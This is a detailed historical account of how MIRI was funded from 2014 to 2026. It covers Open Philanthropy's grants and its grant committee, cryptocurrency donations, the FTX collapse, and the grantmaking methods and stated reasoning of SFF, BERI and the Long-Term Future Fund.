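Open Philanthropy said that it now aimed to supply about half of MIRI's yearly budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explained that the funder usually preferred not to go above half, because it wanted the organisations it supported to stay independent and financially stable if it withdrew. MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of how much MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. The $1.25 million was half of that estimate, which must therefore have been $2.5 million. The increase was also conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

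If G is the grant and D is what everyone else gives, the limit is

G ≤ ½(G + D), which simplifies to G ≤ D.

Open Philanthropy could thus give no more than all other donors combined. If it wanted to give more, an extra dollar from a small donor would let it add a dollar of its own, much as in a matching challenge. Some donors concluded that their gifts to such charities were in effect matched.

For MIRI this was mostly untrue. Open Philanthropy had already fixed its contribution, and the fundraiser at the end of 2017 brought in $2.5 million, enough to cover the other donors' half for two years. Further gifts did not automatically bring in more money from Open Philanthropy. MIRI reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more, but only if MIRI could use the money well, Open Philanthropy thought the extra spending valuable enough, and other donors gave more too. Karnofsky later said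 that people had exaggerated the rule, which he described as nervousness about being the dominant funder. He said that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of the funding for many organisations, and sometimes 95%. He thought that small donors did draw in some extra money, but less than a dollar for each dollar they gave.

MIRI's conservative estimate soon proved far too low. MIRI expected to spend $3.5 million in 2018, and by late 2019 it estimated its 2019 spending at around $6 million. The $1.25 million therefore fell from half of the planned budget to 36% and then 21% of spending.

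### The retraining grant and the grant of 2019

Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI was small and, unlike the others, restricted to one project. The $150,000 grant, made in June 2018 according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, was for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technically skilled people who were thinking of moving into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI believed that stipends would make it easier for them to leave their jobs, and expected each to need three to six months.

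The retraining grant suited MIRI's shift towards recruiting programmers and engineers. The 2017 grant was general support, so MIRI could also spend it on the new work. Open Philanthropy had increased its funding because of a theorem in agent foundations, but some of the extra money probably went to a different kind of research.

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant of $2,112,500 to the payments it was already making. MIRI (2019) calculated that this would raise Open Philanthropy's support from $1.4 million in 2018 to about $2.31 million in 2019:

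$1,250,000 + ½ × $2,112,500 = $2,306,250.

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a grant of $2,652,500, including $540,000 added that November. Open Philanthropy expected the money to support alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships.

### The committee

Open Philanthropy had changed how it decided the size of such grants. Until then, one programme officer had recommended an amount for each organisation. As its grants to organisations in the effective altruism movement grew, it found these amounts hard to set well and felt it didn't understand the organisations deeply enough to hold them to account for so much money. It set up the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a small group of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations.

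According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, committee members read material that the organisations had submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each organisation could use. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the grant amounts.

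Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgment. Suppose five members vote to give an organisation $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million and $9 million. A majority would support at most $2 million, but the average is $3 million. One enthusiast can raise a grant well above what most members favour. This fits what Open Philanthropy calls hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. In 2017 one enthusiastic reviewer had outweighed a group of sceptical advisers, and averaging formally allowed for that kind of influence.

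The 2016 reviewers had judged particular papers, but each committee member had to decide how much MIRI should get compared with very different organisations, or with keeping the money. Mathematics could not settle that question. One of the other organisations was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy said helps the effective altruism community in a variety of ways. The committee later set two grants for it totalling $7.5 million.

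Reviewing papers would also have become less informative, because MIRI now kept its research private by default. The committee may have learned more about this work than the public did, but Open Philanthropy said only that committee members read what the organisations submitted.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned a more thorough review after two years, but its accounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants do not mention one. In both accounts, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before and that the committee had set the amount. It used almost the same sentence for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the wording may have been standard rather than a fresh judgment of MIRI.

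Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was very unsure how to set the right grant amounts, and that individual donors sometimes thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. A donor would have made this mistake by taking the growing grants to mean that experts had approved MIRI's recent research.

### The grant of 2020

The committee's next grant to MIRI, in February 2020, was nearly three times as large. It came to $7,703,750 over two years, the biggest that MIRI had ever received. MIRI added the second half of the original 2019 grant, which was due that year, and worked out the yearly average:

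$7,703,750 + $1,056,250 = $8,760,000

$8,760,000 ÷ 2 = $4,380,000.

The total is a much rounder number than the grant, so the committee may have decided MIRI should get $8.76 million over the two years and subtracted what Open Philanthropy already owed, though neither organisation said so.

MIRI described $4.38 million a year as roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies an average budget of

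$4.38 million ÷ 0.60 = $7.3 million.

MIRI had planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, so it must have expected to spend about $7.8 million in 2021. The table compares Open Philanthropy's payments with MIRI's expected spending. The higher figure for 2019 assumes that Open Philanthropy paid the November addition at once, as MIRI's sum for 2020–21 suggests.

| Period | Open Philanthropy's payments | MIRI's expected spending | Share |
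|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 million | $3.5 million | 40% |
| 2019 | $2.31 million to $2.85 million | about $6 million | 38% to 47% |
| 2020–21, yearly average | $4.38 million | about $7.3 million | 60% |

A limit of half would have allowed about $3.65 million a year in 2020 and 2021, so Open Philanthropy went over it by some $730,000 a year. It didn't explain why in its short account of the grant. Karnofsky later said that Open Philanthropy sometimes estimated how much money all the interested long-term donors had, then paid its share of an organisation's costs, often about two-thirds. It may have done this for MIRI. Other donors were also falling behind, as the weak fundraiser of December 2019 had just shown.

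The size of the grant seems to have surprised MIRI, which said the new money, including smaller grants from BERI and the Long-Term Future Fund, left it in an "unexpectedly good position" to expand its research team. If so, the committee gave MIRI more than it was counting on, which made faster growth possible at a time when small donors were giving less.

### The dropped partnership with Ben Delo

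About a fifth of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, had announced that Delo would give around $5 million a year at first for grants that Open Philanthropy would choose, all aimed at improving the long-term future. When MIRI announced its grant, it attributed $1.46 million to Delo and about $6.24 million to Open Philanthropy's main funders.

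Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges. It says it never received any money from him, and that Moskovitz and Tuna paid the full amount of the grants it had expected him to share. The amount MIRI received did not change. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* still lists $6,243,750, which excludes Delo's planned share, so a total based on Good Ventures' records will be $1.46 million too low.

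### Why no comparable grant followed

Open Philanthropy's five grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 add up to $14,756,250, within $1,800 of the total MIRI credited to it in November 2021. By April 2026 that total had grown by only about $1.17 million, less than Open Philanthropy paid in 2018 alone.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for stopping, but several things changed at about the time a renewal would have been due. The 2020 grant covered spending up to the end of 2021. In February 2022 Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee that had set MIRI's last two grants and gave its work to two of its own teams. Around 2022, by MIRI's account, its main focus was also moving from technical research to public warnings about AI. Open Philanthropy had made its earlier grants, though hesitantly, to support MIRI's research.

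In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk", but said that a large, ambitious research project of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, although it had been the right bet. Open Philanthropy's largest grant covered the same two years. The project's failure may have influenced Open Philanthropy's later decisions, but this is an inference.

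MIRI also had little need for another grant. It received large cryptocurrency gifts in the spring of 2021, and later said that the support it received in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. Even at the end of 2024 it had just over two years of reserves, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). The committee had considered how much more money each organisation could use. If a successor had considered the same question in 2022, it would have found that MIRI had plenty of cash and a shrinking research programme. This is probably most of the explanation for the first few years, but it works less well for late 2025, when MIRI was asking the public for $6 million.

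Some people in AI safety believe that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy because the funder had become reluctant to support anyone who might embarrass it or its main donor. The critic who gave the fullest version of this account described it as partly speculation. Another person in the same discussion suggested instead that Open Philanthropy by then funded little technical safety research and had few staff working on it. Moskovitz's own gift of $10 million in 2026 shows that he, at least, had no lasting objection to supporting MIRI. But by then MIRI mainly did public communication and policy, so the gift is weak evidence of whether Open Philanthropy would have funded more mathematics.

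## Cryptocurrency gifts, 2014 to 2021

In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts of cryptocurrency worth almost $20 million between them, more than Open Philanthropy had given it in five years. Such gifts had started on a much smaller scale in January 2014, when Jed McCaleb gave MIRI about $500,000 in XRP, the currency of his payment network Ripple. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, this was the largest single gift in MIRI's history up to then. At the price of about 2 cents, it came to roughly

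$500,000 ÷ $0.02 = 25 million XRP.

In late 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, decided that MIRI should accept XRP as well as bitcoin, and asked McCaleb for advice. McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of giving MIRI some XRP. Muehlhauser hadn't known that McCaleb liked MIRI's research. He planned to use the money to help hire mathematicians to work full-time on parts of the theory of Friendly AI.

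MIRI could not easily spend that much XRP. It exchanged some for dollars and bitcoin, sold some to supporters, and kept what Muehlhauser called "a significant chunk" as an investment. He didn't say how much MIRI kept, but part of the money for new mathematicians now depended on the price of XRP.

### The windfalls of 2017

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in ether, the Ethereum platform's currency. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) described the gift as a surprise and as MIRI's largest to date. Seven months earlier, MIRI had missed its fundraiser's basic target by $160,000. The gift equaled more than half of the roughly $1.9 million MIRI spent in 2017.

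MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported the gift together with a shift in research priorities. Staff changes explain the shift better than the gift does. Four researchers had joined, but Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left and Andrew Critch was on leave. Timelines records that MIRI therefore expected to do relatively little work on its machine learning agenda over the next year.

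That December MIRI held the most successful fundraiser of its research years. It wanted to hire about ten more research staff, mostly software engineers, and set three targets according to how much of this plan each would fund (MIRI 2017). With $625,000 it could hire as planned in 2018 but would probably have to slow down or stop in 2019. With $850,000 it could carry out the full two-year plan, and with $1.25 million it could hire faster or offer higher salaries. The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target.

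About 66% of this, or $1.65 million, was in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether. The remaining $850,000 would have just met the middle target, and falls between what MIRI raised in its 2016 and 2018 drives. The comparison is rough, because some cryptocurrency donors would no doubt have given dollars instead, but without the price boom 2017 would probably have been a good year rather than an extraordinary one.

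Six people supplied $1.49 million, nine-tenths of the cryptocurrency in the drive. MIRI listed $763,970 in ether from Vitalik Buterin, $367,575 from Christian Calderon and $59,251 from Marius van Voorden. Three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, added $300,000 in matching money, also in cryptocurrency. Large gifts raised the average to about $7,000, but judging by MIRI's breakdown, nearly two-thirds of its donors gave less than $500.

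The poker players had offered to match donations to MIRI and nine other organisations until the end of December, with a limit of $300,000 for MIRI. MIRI's supporters reached that limit within two weeks. The whole challenge raised $4.5 million in under three weeks, including the matching money. Buterin gave near the end of the drive, so his gift probably wasn't matched, and neither were those of small donors who waited.

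MIRI had already raised about $3.16 million in 2017 before the drive began, including $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy. With the drive, its income for the year was nearly $5.7 million, about three times its spending. Before it knew the result, MIRI had told its long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects, though it also said it didn't know of any better use for the next dollar.

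### The anonymous investors

Another Ethereum investor, this one in Canada, gave $1.02 million in 2018. The gift went through a fund that the charity Rethink Charity Forward had set up to give Canadian donors to MIRI a tax advantage. MIRI (2018) called the donor "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2" to distinguish them from the person who had given $1.01 million the year before.

Either of these two donors may have made the much larger 2021 gift, because MIRI dated that donor's earlier gift to 2017 when it announced the 2021 gift, but to 2018 on its transparency page. If 2018 is correct, the Canadian made the 2021 gift, which was MIRI's largest.

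The transparency page is somewhat more convincing because it distinguishes the investors by year, including a third who gave in 2026. In the announcement, MIRI could easily have confused two anonymous donors who had given almost the same amount. But MIRI wrote the announcement just after dealing with the donor, so the mistake could be on the later page.

### The gifts of May 2021

The large gift of 2021 consisted of 3,001 MKR. These tokens give their holders a vote in running MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. On 12 May, the day before MIRI announced this gift, Buterin sent it 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, which MIRI had not expected. The implied prices are

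$15,592,829 ÷ 3,001 ≈ $5,196 for one MKR

$4,378,159 ÷ 1,050 ≈ $4,170 for one ether.

Buterin's two large gifts, in 2017 and 2021, account for all but about $269,000 of the $5,411,216 that MIRI credits to him. MIRI mentioned no conditions on his ether, but the MKR donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the proceeds in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5,592,829 available in 2025.

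The table compares this schedule with MIRI's spending, using figures from *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. The update gives only a range for most years, and its 2024 and 2025 figures were forecasts.

| Year | Available from the gift | MIRI's total spending | Share the gift could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2,500,000 | $5.4–7.7 million | 32–46% |
| 2022 | $2,500,000 | $5.4 million | 46% |
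| 2023 | $2,500,000 | $5.4–7.7 million | 32–46% |
| 2024 | $2,500,000 | $5.6 million | 45% |
| 2025 | $5,592,829 | $6.5–7 million | 80–86% |

For four years, then, MIRI could count on this one donor for somewhat less than half of its costs. That is valuable to an employer, since a researcher is more likely to take a job if the money for it will still be there in three years. MIRI still had to find the rest. At a spending rate of $5.5 million a year, it needed

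$5.5 million − $2.5 million = $3 million

a year from other sources, and Buterin's ether could fill that gap for nearly a year and a half.

The schedule also makes MIRI's reserves harder to interpret. The $15.6 million equals 2.8 years of spending at $5.5 million a year. But if MIRI had had no other money, it would have run short before the end of the first year, while still holding $13 million it wasn't allowed to spend.

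The limit was probably not much of a constraint. MIRI could spend $2.5 million of the restricted money each year and save its unrestricted money, so the limit would stop it only if it wanted to spend more than $2.5 million plus everything else it had. A fast-growing institute might have wanted to. MIRI's spending had risen from $1.9 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020, and a donor who had watched this might well have wanted to prevent a single gift from leading to a second expansion. MIRI didn't publish the donor's reason, and its spending soon fell anyway.

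In late 2021, MIRI offered $200,000 for a collection of interactive stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, and another $1 million to make the collection ten times larger. It hoped to train language models to show their thinking, so that people could understand the models better. The experiment had little to do with agent foundations. The full offer of $1.2 million was almost half of what the restricted gift allowed MIRI to spend in a year.

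The delay also meant that much of the gift could pay for work other than research, which the donor may not have intended. About $10.6 million, or 68%, became available only in 2023 or later, and by then MIRI was turning to public communication and policy. The donor apparently hadn't restricted the money to research.

### Reasons for giving

The cryptocurrency donors left much less of a record of their reasons than Tallinn or Open Philanthropy did. CoinDesk reported that McCaleb was interested in AI and the idea of a technological singularity, and Muehlhauser called him a fan of the research. MIRI described the anonymous donor of 2021 only as a long-time supporter, and it announced Buterin's gift that year without saying why he had made it.

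None of these donors seems to have published a review of the research. Open Philanthropy had commissioned expert reviews before it gave $500,000, while the MKR gift was 31 times as large and has no publicly known assessment behind it. The donors may have looked into MIRI privately, and someone who had followed it for years might have known the researchers well. They were also giving away their own money and had no obligation to explain their decisions.

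The timing makes it unlikely that the donors of May 2021 were rewarding results. In December 2020 MIRI had announced that the research it began in 2017 was progressing slowly and that it needed to change course. It had also kept most of that research private. A donor who read the update and gave anyway must have trusted the people at MIRI to find a better approach, or cared more about keeping MIRI going than about any particular project. Both reasons are defensible in a field where nobody has a reliable test of progress, but they make the money very weak evidence that the research was good, even though it totaled more than Open Philanthropy's grants.

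From 2014 to 2021, the gifts that MIRI clearly received in cryptocurrency add up to about $23 million:

- $0.5 million from McCaleb
- $1.01 million from the investor of 2017
- $1.65 million in the 2017 fundraiser
- $15.59 million from the MKR donor
- $4.38 million from Buterin in 2021

This is more than one and a half times the $14.8 million that Open Philanthropy gave between 2016 and 2020. Anna Salamon had wanted researchers to have secure funding without having to justify each project. The cryptocurrency donors came closest to providing this, but most of their money came too late, when MIRI was already losing confidence in its research.

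### Price risk

MIRI handled the MKR quite differently from McCaleb's XRP. It sold all of the tokens, and the decision turned out well. In July 2023 the investment firm a16z was moving MKR to an exchange in batches of 1,380, each worth roughly $1.5 million according to CoinDesk (2023), or about $1,090 a token. At that price MIRI's 3,001 tokens would have been worth

3,001 × $1,090 ≈ $3.3 million,

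79% less than it had received, and MKR had just risen sharply. If MIRI had kept the tokens and sold them only as the schedule allowed, it might have lost most of the gift. It could also have gained if the price had risen, but a charity with salaries to pay has little reason to take that risk.

MIRI could protect the value of a gift by selling it quickly, but the value of future gifts still depended on what its donors' holdings were worth. In April 2022, Buterin gave Ukrainian causes 1,500 ether worth about $5 million, or $3,330 each. He later sold 500 MKR for 353 ether, worth about $581,000 according to BeInCrypto, or about $1,650 each. If he had repeated his 2021 gift of 1,050 ether, which was worth $4.4 million at the time, MIRI would have received about $3.5 million at the first price and $1.7 million at the second.

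Having several cryptocurrency donors also protects an organization less than having several donors with unrelated fortunes, because the main cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together. In 2019, for example, some holders told MIRI they were waiting for better prices before giving again.

When MIRI set its targets in 2017, it counted the grants it expected but left out large surprise donations, because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". This was sensible, but the windfalls still affected its plans because they raised its reserves, and MIRI hired on the basis of its reserves. It then had to keep paying salaries after cryptocurrency prices fell. Open Philanthropy's larger grants of 2019 and 2020 helped to cover them, so MIRI never had to find out whether it could have kept its new staff on cryptocurrency gifts alone.

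### Alameda Research and the collapse of FTX

MIRI lists $132,226 in past contributions from Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Alameda appears to have given the money in 2020 or early 2021. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after billions of dollars of customers' money went missing.

MIRI also sold Alameda some donated MKR in early 2021, because the tokens were hard to turn into dollars on Coinbase, a large US exchange. Alameda had offered to help charities in the effective altruism movement with awkward transactions of this kind. The sale was not a donation, since Alameda got tokens for its money, but it could easily have involved more than the $132,226.

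The bankruptcy seriously affected some other charities. FTX's new managers tried to recover its gifts to repay customers, and collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. Stanford University decided to return the money it had received. A lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school, alleged that the university had received some $5.5 million, Fortune (2023) reported.

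The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a charity that Paul Christiano founded to work on AI safety, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that ARC would set it aside until the charity could return it responsibly. ARC called this an easy decision because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money.

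MIRI had much less at stake. Alameda's donation was under 1% of what MIRI received in cryptocurrency, and MIRI could have repaid it without cutting any work. FTX's lawyers pursued the largest gifts first and thought the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth, although some charities that had received less than $50,000 still got letters asking for the money back. MIRI still listed the donation in April 2026, which is weak evidence that it had not returned the money.

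People who discussed FTX's collapse afterwards disagreed about why FTX had given MIRI so little. One suggestion was that Bankman-Fried's foundation drew its staff from Oxford and avoided people in the San Francisco Bay Area who remembered a bitter split at Alameda in 2018. Another was that he didn't share MIRI's views about AI. Someone else argued that MIRI had benefited indirectly, because FTX's grants to other groups left other funders with more money to give. That is plausible for AI safety as a whole, but in 2022 MIRI relied largely on gifts from the previous two years and was hardly competing for funding.

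## Survival and Flourishing Fund, BERI and Long-Term Future Fund grants

Jaan Tallinn had given to MIRI on his own judgment since at least 2010. From 2019 he gave much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks small panels of advisers where the money should go. SFF took over most of the grantmaking of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that MIRI researcher Andrew Critch had created. According to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of SFF's homepage, SFF's yearly totals rose from $2 million in 2019 to $41 million in 2024, and the total for all years reached $152 million by the end of 2025.

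MIRI also received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donors' money through Effective Altruism Funds. SFF, BERI and the LTFF all gave MIRI much less than Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency donors did, but SFF and the LTFF documented how they made their decisions far better than the cryptocurrency donors did.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its grant-making method the *S-process*, short for "Simulation Process". Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes a round in which six "recommenders" gave each applicant a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. They revised the curves as they talked. The funders (Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and SFF itself) drew similar curves for how far they wanted to defer to each recommender. Software then combined all the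 curves into suggested grants.

In a later round, which gave out $9.6 million, recommenders set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. They also rated an imaginary applicant called "hold", meaning keeping the money until another round. The software then cycled through the recommenders, allocating $1,000 on each turn to whatever that recommender valued most at that point, until no money was left.

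An invented example shows why the turns matter. Suppose Ana and Ben each direct $100,000, and a mathematics institute and a policy group have applied. Either applicant could use up to $200,000, and the value of a further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at that amount. The recommenders give these scores:

| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar to the mathematics institute | 10 | 0 | 5 |
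| First dollar to the policy group | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Any dollar kept for later | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ana gives to the institute on every turn until another dollar there is worth no more to her than a dollar kept:

10 × (1 − x ÷ 200,000) = 6, so x = $80,000.

Meanwhile, Ben gives the policy group $50,000, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6 as well. Ana therefore keeps her last $20,000, and Ben keeps $50,000. The institute gets $80,000 even though half the panel thinks it is worthless.

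A panel that averaged its scores would have given the institute nothing, because the institute's average score of 5 is below 6 from the first dollar. Open Philanthropy's committee instead averaged the dollar amounts its members proposed. If Ana and Ben had each voted on how to divide the whole $200,000, Ana would have proposed $80,000 for the institute and Ben nothing, so it would have received $40,000. With Ana and five members who voted like Ben, it would have received about $13,300. Under the S-process, Ana could still give it the full $80,000 in either case, as long as the funders let her direct that much.

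SFF says it designed its grant-making system to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants do not represent the panel's average opinion. This approach suits research like MIRI's, which a few qualified people had admired even though most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted it.

A weakness of the method is that Ben's zero has the same effect whether he thinks the institute is useless or believes it will do serious harm. In the early rounds, any recommender could veto SFF's endorsement of a grant, but a funder could still pay it. The panel in the $9.6 million round unanimously gave up this veto because people would have taken an unused veto as approval.

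The curves also help applicants who can plausibly spend a lot. If the institute persuaded Ana that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, the same calculation would give it $160,000, provided she had that much to direct. She would still value its first dollar the same as before. One recommender therefore advised applicants to ask for large amounts.

Funders keep control of the process. Tallinn chose the recommenders in the $9.6 million round, partly at random, and the largest amount any of them directed was about twice the smallest. Funders can also adjust the final amounts, or use what they have learned to make grants the panel did not endorse.

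### What MIRI received from SFF

SFF's announcements list some grants for MIRI itself and others that MIRI received on behalf of AI Impacts, the forecasting project that MIRI had long supported.

- **Late 2019.** SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $100,000 for AI Impacts and nothing for MIRI's own work.
- **First half of 2020.** SFF's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* names MIRI among the grantees. Tallinn's share was $280,000, McCaleb's $40,000 and SFF's own $20,000, for a total of $340,000.
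- **Second half of 2020.** Tallinn gave MIRI $543,000 for general support. This was about 15% of the $3.6 million on the list, and only the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received more.
- **First half of 2021.** SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) again lists money for AI Impacts, $221,000 from Tallinn and $82,000 from McCaleb, but none for MIRI itself.
- **Late 2023.** SFF recommended more support for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity.
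- **2025.** SFF offered to match up to $1.6 million in MIRI's December fundraiser. MIRI also appears, with figures of $30,000 and $160,000, in SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), but that is a list of suggestions for other donors and not of grants.

The two grants of 2020 came to $883,000, about 18% of everything SFF organised that year.

MIRI credits SFF with $3,372,000 up to April 2026, much more than these grants add up to. The match probably accounts for nearly half of it. MIRI may also be counting the money for AI Impacts and grants from other rounds. It is also unclear whether MIRI lists Tallinn's S-process grants under his name or SFF's. MIRI's total for Tallinn himself rose by $546,000 between November 2021 and April 2026. That is so close to the $543,000 grant of late 2020 that MIRI may have been slow to add that grant to its list.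 If so, most of the apparent increase in Tallinn's direct giving since 2021 is money he had already granted while MIRI was still doing a lot of research.

### BERI's grants

BERI gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019. MIRI already counted BERI among its largest funders of the previous few years. BERI gave MIRI $1,101,000 in total, so it must have given about $201,000 in addition to its 2019 and 2020 grants.

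MIRI expected another $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and included it when it told donors how long its reserves would last. BERI gave $300,000. MIRI corrected its estimate when it announced the grant, but didn't say why the amount was lower. The other $300,000 would have covered about 16 days of MIRI's planned annual budget of $6.8 million.

The most likely explanation is that BERI had handed most of its grantmaking to SFF, which granted MIRI $340,000 in its first round of 2020. Together the two sources gave MIRI slightly more than it had expected from BERI alone. MIRI could not have relied on that total in advance, because it had moved from a funder whose grants it thought it could predict to a panel in which one person's enthusiasm might decide the amount.

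### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made four grants to MIRI between 2018 and 2020, worth $678,994 in all:

| Payout | Grant to MIRI | Share of the fund's money in that round | Who gave the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $488,994 | 53% | Nick Beckstead |
| November 2018 | $40,000 | 42% | The fund's managers jointly |
| March 2019 | $50,000 | 6% | Oliver Habryka |
| April 2020 | $100,000 | 20% | Helen Toner |

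Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's investigation in 2016, made the largest grant when he was giving up managing two funds and paid out everything left in them. The quality of MIRI's research had little to do with it. The EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018), his account of both funds' grants, says the recipients were much less short of money than before. He suggested that they spend the grants on saving their employees' time, for example on better electronics or childcare. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to the number of staff, with somewhat more for MIRI because donors had put more money into the LTFF than into the other fund. For his opinion of each organisation, he referred readers to Open Philanthropy's published reasons, so this grant added no new assessment of MIRI.

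The Long-Term Future Fund's new managers made the next grant, $40,000 to MIRI, after a very short application process. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) calls MIRI's research one promising approach and repeats MIRI's own view that it could use more money. This is little justification for a grant of that size, but the managers acknowledged that they had been in a hurry.

### Habryka's reasons

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, gave a much fuller account in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* write-up (2019). He saw MIRI as trying to do for intelligent agents what Turing and Shannon had done for computation and information. He had been pessimistic about MIRI's methods, but logical induction surprised him. He now thought the methods could in principle make progress, though he wasn't sure logical induction would lead to more theory.

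By then MIRI kept much of its research private, which Habryka did not discuss. MIRI's core staff had worked on AI safety when it brought them no money or status, and he took this as a strong sign of integrity. He therefore expected them to be right fairly often, even when he couldn't see why a project of theirs was good. The same reasoning would support funding research that the funder had not read.

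The argument is stronger evidence that MIRI's staff were sincere than that they were right, since people also persist for years with mistaken theories. Habryka had other evidence of their ability. MIRI had hired early employees of several good start-ups and a core developer of the programming language Haskell, and he considered its operations staff the best he had dealt with. But even with these staff, the research for which MIRI had recruited many of its programmers went slowly. The grant may still have been a sensible gamble, but the slow progress shows how little a funder could infer about private research from the people doing it.

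Habryka also gave weight to MIRI's other supporters, including Open Philanthropy, BERI and Tallinn. Their support was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Open Philanthropy's larger grants stemmed from a single favourable review. With the invented numbers used earlier, a second, independent favourable review would raise the chance of progress from 80% to 94%, but if the second funder gives because the first one did, the chance should stay at 80%.

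### Why only $50,000

Despite this praise, the grant would have covered only about three days of MIRI's spending in 2019. Habryka thought MIRI was already well funded and that an extra dollar would do more elsewhere. He said he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars a year to give away.

He wasn't comfortable with this reasoning. Funders in effective altruism tended to stop once an organisation had filled its funding gap, but he expected a few projects to do vastly more good than the rest. A project's staff, its general philosophy and its choice of problem probably determine much of its value, and those don't change when it gets richer. Suppose MIRI's early money did 20 times as much good as an average grant, and that its latest dollar does only a fifth as much good as its early ones. It would still do

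20 × ⅕ = 4

times as much good as an average grant.

Habryka then listed reasons to hold back. He might not be able to tell which projects were exceptional. Funders might learn more by supporting many groups, especially if it takes years to judge a group. Too much money could also lead an organisation to hire too fast and lose focus, or attract people who wanted the money more than the mission. He ended up confused about how much good another dollar for MIRI would do.

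The last worry applies fairly well to MIRI, whose spending roughly tripled between 2017 and 2019. But it wasn't really his decision how much MIRI could absorb. Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million, more than 150 times as much.

### Toner's reasons

A year later, in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2020* (2020), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called MIRI a challenging organisation to evaluate, because much of its public work fitted no existing discipline and depended on guesses about the future of AI, and it kept much of its other work private. She still recommended $100,000, citing the team's record, some recent hires, and signs that established outsiders thought highly of some of its work. Her main example was a decision theory paper accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal.

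Daniel Dewey had remarked in 2017 that few professional philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory, so a selective journal's decision to publish a paper was good evidence of a kind that MIRI had mostly lacked. But the paper was public philosophy, and the grant would help pay for a good deal of private research. A reader had to assume that the people who had written a good paper would also do the private research well.

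### A small community

Many of the people who recommended grants knew or worked with the recipients. In the LTFF's March 2019 round, Habryka recommended $20,000 for a housemate. The LTFF also gave $150,000 that round to the Center for Applied Rationality, which technically employed him because it handled LessWrong's operations. Another fund manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 for a man with whom he had founded a company. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of that man and two others Zhu recommended, and MIRI also received a grant in the same round.

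The two funds also shared staff and money. Habryka, Zhu and BERI's founder, Critch, were recommenders in SFF's first S-process round. The named recommenders for the first half of 2021 included Habryka, who was also an LTFF manager, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts. That round's published list includes $1,055,000 for LessWrong, $303,000 for AI Impacts and $675,000 for the LTFF. In 2017 the LTFF gave BERI $14,838 after Critch asked for $50,000, according to the fund's *March 2017* (2017).

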